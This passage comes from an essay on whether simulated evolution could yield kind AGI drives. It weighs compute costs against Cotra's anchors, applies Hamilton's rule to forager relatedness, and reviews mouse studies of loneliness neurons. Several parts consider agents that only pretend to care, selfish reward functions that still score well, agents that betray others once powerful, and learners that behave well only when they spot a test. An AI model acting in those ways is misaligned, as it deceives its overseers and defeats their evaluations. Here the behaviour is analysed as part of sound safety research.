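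In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes (2021) argues that the multiplier should be well below 1 if engineers come to understand the brain's learning algorithm. In his view, 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is the computation needed to imitate neurons on a chip, so it already includes the inefficiency. Imitating neurons also takes more computation than necessary when somebody understands the algorithm they run. He imagines a circuit of 30 neurons that sends a wave of activity around in a loop. A programmer who knew this could replace the circuit with one line of code for a sine function.

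The evolution anchor covers every animal that has had neurons. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one was no brainier than a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10⁴ FLOP per second. Neurons appeared about 10¹⁶ seconds ago, so the total is

10²¹ × 10⁴ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra gave this anchor a weight of 10 percent in her forecast and the lifetime anchor 5 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes that many of her assumptions have held up well but that her central date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. The anchors are still useful for estimating the computation a search would need, because that estimate depends on the multiplication and not on the date.

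Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had earlier priced evolution by counting neurons. They gave each of the world's 10¹⁹ insects the brain of a fruit fly, with 10⁵ neurons, and added a factor of ten for all other animals. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 FLOP with a very simple model and over a million with a realistic one. To get through a billion years of this in one year, a computer would have to sustain between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. (The low end appears to be too low by a factor of 1,000, since the numbers they list multiply out to 10³⁴. Sustained for a year, that rate comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's total.)

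An engineer wouldn't have to repeat all of evolution's computation. Much of natural selection went into things like the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom think that avoiding this waste would reduce the computation by many orders of magnitude, but they cannot say whether by 5, 10 or 25.

The lifetime anchor estimates the computation needed for a single inner loop, assuming developers already have both a learning algorithm and a reward function. The evolution anchor estimates the computation needed for an outer loop that had to produce everything from the neuron onward. If people write the learning algorithm and search only for the social part of the reward function, the computation needed should fall somewhere between the two estimates, but they differ by a factor of 10¹⁷.

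### Whether evolution was lucky

Shulman and Bostrom question whether evolution would produce intelligence again on a second run, as anyone who uses the amount of computation evolution used as a guide must assume. Suppose that intelligent life evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Its inhabitants would still find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence were common. This is an observation selection effect. If people owe their existence to such luck, an engineer might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets before one produced anything intelligent.

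Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of some kind. All evolved observers find that they evolved, so that fact alone is not evidence either way. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist, which makes it overwhelmingly likely that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no evidence.

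They also look at traits that evolved more than once, because the selection effect doesn't guarantee that observers will see those. Octopuses, crows and elephants evolved intelligence separately from humans, which rules out some ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) cites a calculation by Ege Erdil in which luck adds at most six orders of magnitude to Cotra's figure, and possibly nothing.

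The same reasoning applies to social instincts. Parental care and group living have evolved in many lineages, so they probably didn't take extraordinary luck. But if no species could build a technological civilization without something like human sympathy for strangers, every civilization would find that its ancestors had evolved it, however unlikely that was. A simulated evolution might then fail to reproduce it.

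### The cost of the simulated world

Cotra counted the computation inside brains and added nothing for simulating their environment. She thought the agents would probably need more computation than their environment, since programs that play video games used about as much as the games themselves and could still be made larger. She was less sure this would hold for environments with complex physics or other creatures.

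In *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, Sempere (2022) objects that neurons respond to stimuli, so a simulation has to compute the stimuli too. Even a program that learns Go needs a simulated board. He doesn't estimate the missing computation, but notes that Minecraft needs around 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per second, while simulating a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere might be far beyond existing supercomputers.

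A commenter on Sempere's essay argued that if simulating the neurons takes 10²⁵ FLOP per simulated second, another 4 × 10²⁴ for the world would hardly change the total. Spread over the Earth's surface, the world's share comes to about 10¹² FLOP per second for each 10-by-10-meter square, roughly what a high-end graphics card provides. Sempere answered that the work is hard to divide up because things move from one square to the next. Another commenter added that simulated worlds may not become cheaper as quickly as machine learning does.

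Ahuja and Schmidt collected figures for the cost of a world over a billion simulated years:

| Simulated world | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One copy of Minecraft | 5 × 10²⁷ |
| The Earth's atmosphere, at the detail of a climate model | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| The whole Earth, judged by the energy available to it | 10⁴⁵ |
| Living things and their surroundings, atom by atom | 10⁶⁰ |

The figures for Minecraft and the climate model are negligible next to 10⁴¹, while the other two are far above it. Ahuja and Schmidt hoped to narrow this range but made little progress, because nobody knows how crude a world can be and still produce intelligent life. Shulman and Bostrom expect a purpose-built world to work better than a close copy of nature. That is plausible for abstract reasoning but less obvious for drives that respond to faces, voices and touch.

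### A smaller search, worked through

Suppose engineers already have a brain-like learning algorithm and want to find only the reward function. They place fifty agents in each simulated world, because social drives involve other agents, and give all fifty the same candidate reward function. Each generation tests 100 candidates, one per world. Over 1,000 generations, the search simulates five million lifetimes.

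The table shows how much computation a search would need with two kinds of learner. The brain-scale learner uses 10²⁴ FLOP in its lifetime, the same as Cotra's anchor before she multiplied it. The small learner uses 10¹⁸ FLOP, enough to simulate a honeybee's brain for about thirty years under the very simple neuron model in Shulman and Bostrom.

| | Brain-scale learner | Small learner |
|---|---|---|
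| One lifetime | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| One world of 50 agents | 5 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| One generation of 100 worlds | 5 × 10²⁷ | 5 × 10²¹ |
| 1,000 generations | 5 × 10³⁰ | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Price at 2019 rates | $50 trillion | $50 million |

The brain-scale search would take 20 billion times less computation than the evolution anchor, but it is still infeasible. Epoch AI estimated that training PaLM, a large Google language model of 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the small search would take twice that. Developers now rarely publish such figures, but outside estimates for the largest training runs of 2025 were around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs of 2026 used ten times as much, the small search would take a thousandth of the computation of one such run, while the brain-scale search would take as much as a thousand runs.

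These totals cover only the agents. If simulating each world for 10⁹ seconds took as much computation as running Minecraft for that long, the 100,000 worlds would add 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is negligible next to the brain-scale search but ten times the computation used by the small learners. Sempere's objection therefore matters most for the search with small learners, unless they have much shorter lives or a much simpler world.

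The totals are also for a single search that works the first time. Since the outcome of the apple games depended on the matching rule and the fitness score, researchers would probably have to repeat the whole search with several versions of both, and in several kinds of world.

### How much information each generation provides

A search can fit within the available computing power and still be too slow to find anything complicated. If the program keeps only the best of 100 candidates in each generation, that choice provides at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. It provides less if the best candidate won partly by luck. Over 1,000 generations, the limit is about 6,600 bits, roughly the content of a long paragraph of plain text.

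Whether this is enough depends on the size of the reward function. The reward networks in the apple games had fourteen adjustable numbers. At ten bits each, they contain 140 bits, so a perfectly efficient search could settle them in about 21 generations. A reward network with 10,000 adjustable numbers would take about 15,000 generations at the same rate. A larger population helps surprisingly little, because choosing the best of 10,000 candidates provides only 13.3 bits, which is twice the information for a hundred times the computation.

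Search programs can do better by using more than the identity of the winner. A complete ranking of 100 candidates can contain up to 525 bits, and exact scores can contain more. A program can use the ranking or scores to shift the next generation toward features the high scorers shared and away from those the low scorers shared. However, much of this extra information would be noise, since two reward functions may differ in score only because one group of agents had worse weather.

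Recombination also raises the limit. When a program copies candidates whole, two useful changes that arise in different candidates compete, and one usually disappears. If it mixes parts of two parents, a child can inherit both. The physicist David MacKay, whose work Shulman and Bostrom cite, calculated upper limits on what natural selection can achieve with and without sex, in a simple model where each gene adds separately to fitness. The population gains about one bit per generation without sex, but with sex the gain can grow with the square root of the number of genes, so 10,000 genes might allow about 100 bits. The parts of a reward function may not add separately to fitness. In Harvest, for instance, the two hidden units had opposite effects, so a child that inherited only one might have done badly.

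Meta-gradients change the count most. If a reward function has 10,000 adjustable numbers, a single lifetime can yield a slope for each, and the signs of those slopes alone could provide thousands of bits. But the slopes are noisy and often correlated. Calculating them would also be far harder over a simulated childhood than in small grid worlds, where Zheng and colleagues already had to cut the calculation short.

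### When one lifetime takes months

Computers can run the worlds of one generation side by side, but the next generation cannot start until those worlds finish. Byrnes estimates that a lifetime of 10²⁴ FLOP might take 140 days. He bases this on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which used about 10²³ FLOP in 14 days of training. At that pace, 1,000 generations would take more than 380 years. Even if a lifetime took a week, 1,000 generations would take 19 years.

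In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that this delay would lead programmers to improve the design themselves instead of leaving it to an automated search. An agent that starts with no knowledge must build up a common-sense understanding of the world before anyone can tell how good its design is. Children need years for this, and the first versions of a brain-like algorithm would barely work, so he expects each trial to take at least weeks or months. He thinks no programming team would wait decades for an automated process to make one small change at a time. They would look at what went wrong in each run, form a hypothesis, test it on a small scale and then change the code themselves, much as programmers ordinarily run and debug a program.

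He adds that such a slow outer loop might provide only dozens of bits of information. These could set some adjustable numbers in a human-written algorithm, but could not design a new learning algorithm.

A commenter objected that automated searches had already done more than this, citing a 2021 study by Co-Reyes and colleagues whose search found temporal-difference learning, a standard way to predict future reward. Byrnes replied that the researchers had deliberately included that method among the possibilities. By his count, the search supplied at most 104 bits, and people wrote the thousands of lines of surrounding code. Another commenter thought that, given the weak progress of such methods, a fully automated route to AGI would probably take about 10³³ operations instead of about 10²⁸, but was still possible.

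The argument about bits is much weaker against a search for social drives alone, because a few hundred bits could specify a fairly elaborate reward function if its designers chose its form well. The argument about time still applies. Many effects of a social drive show up only after an agent has grown up among others, so a short test might not distinguish an agent that cares about its companions from one that has not yet learned to exploit them.

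### Ways to make the search cheaper

Cotra assumed that the cost of computation halves every two and a half years. At that rate, the $50 trillion search would cost about $7 trillion in 2026 and $1 billion in the late 2050s. Better algorithms could bring that date forward. But if computation gets cheaper because the same money buys more chips, not faster ones, each generation of the search would take as long as before, and the whole search would still take centuries.

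Engineers could shorten each trial by starting from agents that have already learned about the world. Byrnes considers a similar approach in the 2021 essay, in which programmers carry an AI's knowledge over from one version to the next and only occasionally start from nothing. He points out that people must then design the store of knowledge as a separate part, so the search can again adjust only settings. This limit matters little in a search over reward functions, because the engineers want to change only the reward function. If each trial needed only 1 percent of a lifetime, the brain-scale search would require 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and take just under four years at AlphaStar's pace.

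The shortcut of starting the search with already-trained agents has two drawbacks. Some social drives probably have much of their effect early in life, as when a newborn's attention to faces determines what it goes on to learn, and the search cannot test those drives. The agents' previous training could also hide the effects of the reward function. If they had learned from human text, they might treat each other decently from the start, and a high fitness score would then be poor evidence for the candidate reward function. Engineers could check for this by training a few agents from scratch with the winning candidate.

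Using small learners reduces the computation most. If 5,000 computers, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run one small learner apiece, a lifetime takes about 17 minutes and 1,000 generations take about twelve days, not counting the computation needed to simulate the world. Researchers could repeat such a search many times with different worlds and fitness scores.

They would then have to transfer the result to a much larger learner. AI developers already do something similar. Byrnes believes that OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 at full size only once, with settings extrapolated from smaller models, and he expects a brain-like AGI to need as few as one or two full-length runs. But a learning rate serves the same purpose in small and large models, whereas drives tuned for weak learners may not suit strong ones. A search can favor a drive because it makes up for something the learner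 couldn't work out, as the penalty for thirst did in the grid world, or because the learner was too weak to find a harmful way of satisfying it.

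## How closely a simulation must match the human past

A search with small learners might be feasible, but someone still has to design their world, including how many relatives live close together, how often the same agents meet again, and whether they can recognize a cheat. Conditions like these helped determine which instincts spread among our ancestors. If kindness evolves under almost any plausible settings, a rough match to the human past will be enough. If it evolves only in a narrow range, designers will have to find out what that past was like or choose the settings on some other basis.

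### Soares's case against a rerun of evolution

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, expects the range to be narrow. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), he argues against the hope that an AI that grows up among other agents, and does better when it treats them well, will come to care about others roughly as people do. Supporters of this hope point out that evolution hasn't turned everyone into a sociopath. They argue that people are good at noticing who cares about them and who only wants a deal, and that those who only want a deal do worse.

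Soares thinks kindness was only one way to win allies. Kind people presumably had more children because others trusted them and allied with them. An agent could earn the same trust through a long record of honesty, or by having a mind that others can inspect. It could also merge with a potential ally, so that neither has to trust the other. Our ancestors couldn't read or merge minds, but programs might be able to. A simulated world that allowed this would give agents a way to cooperate without caring about each other.

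Even if agents evolved to adopt some of each other's goals, many details would remain open. Soares asks how much weight they would give those goals, how long their patience would last, and which kinds of cheating they would notice. Depending on these details, the result could be a creature few people would call kind. Power corrupts humans, for example, and some other sort of power might corrupt an AI in a way its designers didn't know to guard against.

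Soares's next argument is about the structure of the mind. People may understand others with the same mental machinery they use to understand themselves. This would be a convenient shortcut, since other people are human too, and the thought of someone else's pain could then easily cause them some pain of their own. An AI might represent people in a completely different format from the one it uses for itself, and might have no single thing that functions as pain. The social pressures that gave humans empathy could then affect it differently. He offers this as an example of how much architecture can matter, and doesn't claim that AIs will definitely lack empathy.

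Finally, he doubts that kindness would survive an agent's reflection on its own motives. For example, the agent might notice that it is kind only when a smiling person is in front of its camera. It could resolve this inconsistency by extending its kindness to distant people or by abandoning kindness altogether, and which it does might depend on a small difference in how it reasons. This objection applies equally to drives copied from the brain, so it doesn't favor either route.

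In the comments on *Niceness is unnatural*, Byrnes strongly agreed that a blind evolutionary search among cooperating AGIs is a bad way to make them nice. But he pointed out that the people Soares was criticizing mostly talk about learning within a lifetime. He also defended studying human drives, which he said would at least supply worked examples for a future science that could predict what an AGI will come to want from its drives and upbringing. He wouldn't install exact copies of human drives in a machine with no human body or childhood, but he thought engineers who understood the drives could adapt them.

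Another reply came from a reviewer of essays on shard theory, which holds that a mind's values form piece by piece as reinforcement strengthens them. The reviewer called repeating the selection pressures "a doomed plan", since nearly all the possible outcomes would be ruinous. The reviewer also thought it unnecessary, because our past affects us today only through the design it left behind, and anyone who knows the design can ignore the history. If empathy requires an AI to model others with the same circuits it uses to model itself, engineers can design it that way. The reviewer also thought that an agent that already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would avoid changes to itself that it foresaw would remove that value.

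This reply helps only people who can obtain the design. A search has to get the design from a simulated history, so Soares's objection still applies to it. How serious the objection is depends on how sensitive the outcome is to the details of that history, and another commenter complained that Soares had never argued directly for high sensitivity. Evolutionary biology offers a way to calculate the effect of at least one detail, the relatedness of neighbors.

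### Hamilton's rule

The agents that Rosseau and colleagues rewarded for kinship behaved according to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out in 1964. In his version, the cost *c* and the benefit *b* are numbers of offspring, and *r* is relatedness, roughly the share of two individuals' genes that are copies from a recent common ancestor. A gene for helping spreads if

*r* × *b* > *c*

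Suppose that helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the recipient's by 3. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so the benefit of helping a sibling counts as 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the helper's loss, and selection favors helping. First cousins have a relatedness of 0.125, so the same benefit counts as only 0.375, and selection opposes helping. If a designer filled a simulated world with siblings when the real neighbors were cousins, the search would produce the opposite instinct from the one that evolved.

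Agents don't need to know the rule or calculate anything. If they can recognize relatives, selection can produce a drive to favor those relatives. If they can't, selection depends on their average relatedness to everyone they might help, and a drive to help close kin could take the form of warmth toward anyone nearby. The designer therefore needs to know who lived with whom and how well people could recognize their relatives.

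### Who lived with whom

Humans were hunter-gatherers for most of their history, so researchers use living foragers as a guide to the past. Kim Hill and colleagues compared 32 foraging societies in 2011 and found that most adults who lived together were distantly related or unrelated. For *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups* (2021), Dyble, Migliano and colleagues interviewed every adult in 15 camps of the Agta, foragers in the northern Philippines, and built a family tree several generations deep. On average, an adult's relatedness to the other adults in camp was 0.074.

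The next table compares this figure with the others that Dyble and colleagues cite. The last two columns apply Hamilton's rule to an animal that helps randomly chosen members of its group, at a cost of 1.

| Group | Average relatedness | Value of a benefit of 3 | Benefit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaraland mole-rats | 0.46 | 1.38 | 2.2 |
| Meerkats | 0.34 | 1.02 | 2.9 |
| African wild dogs | 0.27 | 0.81 | 3.7 |
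| 34 forager peoples | 0.080 | 0.24 | 12.5 |
| Agta campmates | 0.074 | 0.22 | 13.5 |

At a benefit of 3, selection would favor indiscriminate help among the mole-rats and just barely among the meerkats. Among the foragers, the benefit would have to be about four times as large.

The human figure also depends on whether researchers count in-laws. A woman shares no recent ancestry with her brother's wife, but the couple's future children will be her nieces and nephews. When Dyble and colleagues included in-laws in this way, the Agta figure rose to 0.154 and the benefit needed fell to 6.5. They argue that this is the better measure of what a helper gains.

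Even the choice of average matters. Dyble and colleagues imagine one community of 20 people with a relatedness of 0.1 and another of 100 people with a relatedness of 0.02. The average of the two communities is 0.06, the average over all the people is 0.033, and the average over all pairs of neighbors is 0.023. The benefit needed ranges from 17 to 43, although nothing about the communities has changed. (The average over people is probably the most relevant, since selection acts on what each individual gains from helping.)

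Living foragers may also be a poor sample of past ones. Many live on land unsuitable for farming, and they trade with farmers and deal with states. The Agta trade more than a quarter of their wild food, usually for rice. Settled foragers with marked differences in rank, who may once have been common, are probably underrepresented in the records. Their groups were larger, so relatedness within them was probably lower still. Dyble and colleagues conclude that the social structure of today's mobile foragers is unlikely to have been universal.

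Group size raises a similar difficulty. *Evolution of Multilevel Social Systems in Nonhuman Primates and Humans* describes bands of 35 to 80 foragers, which consist of families and belong to larger communities. The average Agta adult had genetic relatives in about four of the 15 camps. A simulation that isolated each group of agents would leave out visits, marriages between camps and the option to move away from a bad neighbor.

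### Competition, repeated meetings and the choice of partners

Hamilton's rule in its simple form assumes that the extra offspring don't crowd out the helper's other relatives. Suppose a camp can feed only a fixed number of children. A woman gives up one child so that her sister can have three more, and the two additional children displace two others. If the parents who lose them are unrelated to her, the sum is (3 × 0.5) − 1 = 0.5, and selection still favors helping. If those parents are also her siblings, the sum is (3 × 0.5) − 1 − (2 × 0.5) = −0.5, and selection opposes it.

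*Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier's paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition* gives the general result that altruism cannot evolve if individuals help and compete over the same range. Altruism has to benefit neighbors at the expense of individuals farther away. The paper also describes a model in which this pattern evolved under fairly permissive conditions without being built in, which is somewhat reassuring for designers who don't know what the pattern was among early humans.

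In a simulation, how widely agents compete may depend on a line of code that nobody thought of as a social condition. If the program replaces the least successful agent in each world, neighbors compete with each other. If it replaces the least successful agents across all worlds, agents mostly compete with strangers. In the earlier cost example, all fifty agents in a world had the same reward function, and the program compared whole worlds. For selection purposes, their relatedness was 1, as if they were clones. Such a search would favor drives suited to an ant colony more than to a camp of mostly unrelated foragers.

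Since relatedness in forager camps is so low, much of human kindness probably evolved for other reasons, one of which is reciprocity. Suppose two unrelated people can help each other and, as before, helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 3 to the other person. Each stops helping for good once the other refuses, and after each meeting they have a probability *w* of meeting again. If both always help, each can expect a total of 2/(1 − *w*). Someone who refuses at the first meeting gets 3 and then nothing, so helping is better if *w* is greater than one third.

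No one knows the right value of *w* for early humans. Dyble and colleagues scored the stability of Agta camps from 0, if the membership had completely changed between visits, to 1, if it was unchanged. Scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.79. They don't translate directly into *w*, because people who move away may still meet, but they suggest that *w* could vary widely even within one people.

Partner choice can favor real concern for others over careful tracking of who owes what. Suppose that caring about a friend leaves an agent 1 point worse off than pretending to care, and that a pretender who gets caught loses friendships worth 5 points. Caring is the better strategy if friends catch more than one pretender in five. Humans reveal whether they care through their faces, their voices and years of small choices that others remember. Agents that meet briefly on a grid may have no such cues, so a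 search could favor pretense simply because the programmers left out cues such as faces.

Shared child care gives unrelated people another reason to help each other. *Hunter–Gatherer children's close-proximity networks* reports on two forager groups, the Agta and the BaYaka of the Congo Basin. In both groups, unrelated campmates and siblings had the largest total involvement with children, and about half of the unrelated campmates' share came from adults of reproductive age. Among the Agta, reciprocity was the best predictor of who looked after unrelated children. Meerkats also share the care of their young, but they evolved this behavior in groups of close relatives, so a search that reproduced their conditions might produce similar behavior through a different drive.

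Some conditions may have made humans both kinder and more dangerous. In *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism*, Micheletti, Ruxton and Gardner (2020) describe a model by Choi and Bowles in which altruism within groups evolves together with hostility between them. They call the evidence for this link mixed, and add that war may also have changed who was related to whom. The results also depend on modeling choices. In *The Demographic Benefits of Belligerence and Bravery*, the condition under which war favors altruism differs by a factor of two from the one in an earlier analysis that included two sexes and let only males express the trait.

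Weapons are another candidate. The simulations in *The Effects of Extra-Somatic Weapons on the Evolution of Human Cooperation* suggest that weapons favored cooperation with non-relatives, perhaps because a group with weapons could kill even its strongest bully. The evidence from real societies is thin. Of 22 homicides among the !Kung of southern Africa, four looked like community-approved killings of violent people. If the hypothesis is right, a designer who left weapons out of the simulated world for safety might remove one of the pressures that made people cooperative.

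### What evolved more than once

These uncertainties would matter less if kindness tended to evolve in many different ways, and in a loose sense it does. Parental care evolved separately in mammals, birds, some fish and many insects. For reasons like this, one commenter on Soares's essay suggested "Niceness is contingent" as a better title. If selection has made such different animals care for others, a simulation probably doesn't need to match the human past exactly to produce something similar.

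But the drives differ from one species to another. A dominant female meerkat accepts help with her own pups and often kills those of her subordinates. A reed warbler feeds almost anything that begs in its nest, so it will raise a cuckoo that grows to several times the warbler's size. Byrnes suspects that much of human infant care also rests on simple reactions, such as finding a baby's cry unpleasant and the smell of one's own baby pleasant, and that parents learn the rest from their culture. Such reactions work because the cues are usually correlated with the child's welfare. A very capable agent might find ways to stop the crying without helping the child.

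The evidence from convergence therefore makes it likely that a search would find some form of care for young or relatives, but it is much weaker evidence that a search would find concern for strangers who have nothing to offer. Humans are the clearest example of such concern, and one species cannot show how many other histories would have led to the same result.

### Selecting for the wanted behavior directly

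Designers could avoid much of this trouble by not trying to recreate the human past. Instead of selecting for reproductive success, they can choose a score that rewards the behavior they want and design the simulated world to encourage it, much as Wang and colleagues obtained cooperation by matching cooperators with each other. This is a strong reply to Soares because experimenters can set the conditions themselves, without knowing what they were in prehistory.

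Breeders have worked this way for thousands of years. *The Selfish Machine* compares developers' selection of AI systems to domestication, which favors traits such as docility and non-aggression. It argues that selection by people with foresight need not produce selfish systems, even in a ruthless market, although AIs that "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing those calmest around people in each generation. Within decades his team had foxes that sought out human company, without reproducing the history that turned wolves into dogs.

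The foxes show that selecting for behavior can work quickly without recreating the past. The main weakness of this approach is that similar behavior can have different causes. The breeders measured how foxes reacted to people, and couldn't tell from this alone whether they were selecting for affection or for a lack of fear. The difference hardly matters in a fox, but a lack of fear without affection could be disastrous in an AGI.

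Designers also have to decide which kind of care to aim for. In an exchange with Byrnes, another researcher suggested a parent's care for a child. The researcher argued that even a purely selfish agent often has reason to cooperate with its peers, but a baby has little to offer in return, as people may one day have little to offer a superhuman AI. Byrnes didn't see a clear difference, because parents can also gain status and later support from successful children. He thought care for peers and care for children would both need extra tests to find out whether they were truly altruistic.

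### What the score would have to measure

A program can easily record how often agents share food, injure each other or let a neighbor starve. The reasons for their behavior are harder to record, and several reward functions could produce the same behavior in ordinary life. Suppose the score counts gifts of food to hungry neighbors. A reward function that responds to any one of the four things in the first column below would score well.

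| What brings reward | If nobody will find out who gave | If the neighbor has had enough |
|---|---|---|
| The neighbor's relief from hunger | Gives | Stops |
| The act of giving | Gives | Keeps giving |
| Praise for generosity | Doesn't give | Keeps giving if it earns praise |
| The agent's own food, when neighbors repay gifts | Doesn't give | Stops |

Only the first motive is close to what designers want. An agent that enjoys the act of giving might prefer its neighbors to stay hungry so that it can feed them again. Together, the two unusual situations distinguish the four motives, but an evolutionary search that never includes those situations would not favor one motive over another. Partner choice and reciprocity make generous behavior more likely to evolve, but they also make it easier for selfish reward functions to score well.

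Experimenters would therefore have to vary the conditions that affect whether kindness is advantageous, such as relatedness, the range of competition and the chance of meeting again, and see whether similar drives are selected each time. If they were, ignorance about the ancestral environment would matter much less. Before that, researchers could test the method on a species whose family structure they know. If meerkat-like agents with a relatedness of 0.34 didn't learn to help with each other's young, something would be wrong with the simulated bodies, the simulated world or the learning algorithm.

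Researchers would also have to test agents that no longer depend on others. Byrnes has suggested shifting the balance of power in such a simulation to see whether the agents begin to betray each other. An agent that shared food only because it depended on its neighbors should stop sharing once it can take whatever it wants. The test would work best on learners too simple to suspect they are being tested. If more capable learners could recognize a test, counting its results in the score would favor reward functions whose agents behave well whenever they suspect a test.

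## What animal experiments and brain maps show about social circuitry

Copying social drives from the brain doesn't require recreating evolutionary history, but engineers have to find the relevant circuits among the many kinds of neuron packed together in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Neuroscientists have made good progress in finding the circuits for hunger in mice, and have since used the same methods to look for those behind seeking company, parenting, aggression and mating.

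### How researchers identified the hunger neurons

The arcuate nucleus, a small region at the base of the hypothalamus, contains neurons that make a protein called AgRP. To see when these neurons are active, researchers give them a gene for a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens whenever the neuron fires. They watch the glow through a thin lens or optical fiber in the brain of a freely moving mouse. AgRP neurons are active in hungry mice, but in 2015 Zachary Knight's laboratory found that their activity drops within seconds once the mouse detects food, before it has taken a bite.

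To test whether the neurons cause hunger, which recordings can't establish, researchers also control them directly. In optogenetics, they add a gene for a light-sensitive channel to the neurons. Depending on the channel, light then makes the neurons fire or keeps them silent. When Scott Sternson's laboratory switched on AgRP neurons in well-fed mice in 2011, the mice began to eat voraciously within minutes. Mice also learn to avoid places where their AgRP neurons are active, so the state these neurons produce seems unpleasant, as hunger is.

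Disabling neurons tests whether an animal needs them. When researchers destroyed the AgRP neurons of adult mice, the mice stopped eating and starved. But mice that lost the same neurons shortly after birth grew up and ate almost normally, presumably because their brains developed another way to regulate feeding. An experiment that removes neurons early in life can therefore miss what those neurons do in an ordinary adult.

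Researchers also trace connections between neurons, for example with a modified rabies virus that travels backward across a single synapse (the junction between two neurons) and labels the cells that send signals to the infected one. Such work has shown that in the arcuate nucleus, AgRP neurons, which promote hunger, inhibit neighboring POMC neurons, which suppress appetite.

### Isolation neurons and reunion neurons

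Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, found a similar pair of neuron populations involved in the need for company. Working in Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard, they separated adult female mice from their sisters, housed them alone for up to five days, and then reunited each one with a former cagemate for ten minutes. They left out males, which tend to fight or mate after isolation. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more time it spent sniffing, grooming and crawling under its companion. This rebound leveled off after about five days of isolation, and an hour together satisfied the need that had built up.

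All six strains of mice showed a rebound, but its strength varied a lot. The team worked mainly with FVB, the most sensitive strain, and repeated many experiments in the moderately sensitive C57. Isolated FVB mice were no more anxious or interested in objects than others, so the rebound wasn't just general restlessness.

The researchers then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, near the front of the hypothalamus. Some neurons there were active while a mouse was alone, quickly went quiet when a cagemate arrived, and became active again when she left. Liu and colleagues call them isolation neurons. Others, called reunion neurons, did the opposite. In a 2023 version of the study by Liu, Rahman and colleagues, 26 percent of the neurons that responded were isolation neurons and 74 percent were reunion neurons. Both types responded much less to food, a pup, a strange female or being held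 up by the tail. The rebound was stronger when the isolation neurons were more active. C57 mice had about as many isolation neurons as FVB mice, but the neurons were less active in the C57 mice.

To control each population separately, the team used a genetic method that labels only those neurons that are active during a chosen period. The main optogenetic results were:

| What the researchers did | What the mice did |
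|---|---|
| Switched isolation neurons on in mice that had company | Sought more contact |
| Switched isolation neurons on for up to 20 minutes before a meeting | Sought more contact afterwards, especially after longer stimulation |
| Switched isolation neurons off before or during a reunion | Sought less contact |
| Switched reunion neurons on in isolated mice | Sought less contact |
| Switched reunion neurons on in mice that had company | No change |
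| Switched reunion neurons off during a reunion | No change |

Mice avoided a chamber where light switched on their isolation neurons and preferred one where it switched on their reunion neurons. So loneliness in mice seems unpleasant in itself, much like hunger.

The account does not explain the result in the last row of the table. If reunion neurons signal that a mouse has had enough company, silencing them should have prolonged the rebound, but it did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that their method missed some of these neurons, or that mice have other ways of becoming satisfied. Most of these experiments used six to eleven mice, enough to show the direction of an effect but not to measure its size precisely.

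Tracing showed that reunion neurons connect directly to isolation neurons. About 80 percent of reunion neurons are inhibitory, so company can switch off the isolation signal. The isolation neurons have several outputs with separate effects. Stimulating their branch to the lateral habenula, a region involved in unpleasant emotions, made mice avoid the place where they were stimulated but didn't change how much they ate or socialized. Stimulating the branch to the arcuate nucleus only reduced eating. Isolation also activated neurons that release oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and social behavior. Activating these neurons during isolation strengthened the later social rebound, and silencing them weakened it.

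Reunion neurons also project densely to the ventral tegmental area, a source of the dopamine signals that many neuroscientists link to reward. Dopamine rose in the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, when the mice met again. In Byrnes's terms, this would be a route by which the Steering Subsystem sends reward signals to the Learning Subsystem when the animal finds company.

### Touch as the signal for company

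An innate circuit for company needs some way to detect that others are present. Liu and colleagues separated mice from their sisters for three days with a perforated divider that still let them hear and smell each other. The rebound was about as large as after complete isolation. Blind FVB mice behaved like sighted ones, and mice that couldn't detect certain pheromones also had a normal rebound. But when the researchers gave isolated mice a drug that dulls the nerves for touch, the rebound lasted longer, as if contact had become less satisfying.

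The team then tested the effect of touch without another mouse present. After a day alone, FVB mice preferred a tunnel lined with soft cloth to a bare plastic one. Thirty trips through fur-lined tunnels, which took about ten minutes, reduced the rebound when a mouse next met a cagemate, but trips through bare tunnels did not. During such trips, soft touch inhibited more than 90 percent of the 15 isolation neurons recorded and activated about 35 percent of the 27 reunion neurons. C57 mice didn't prefer the soft tunnel, so touch may matter less to them.

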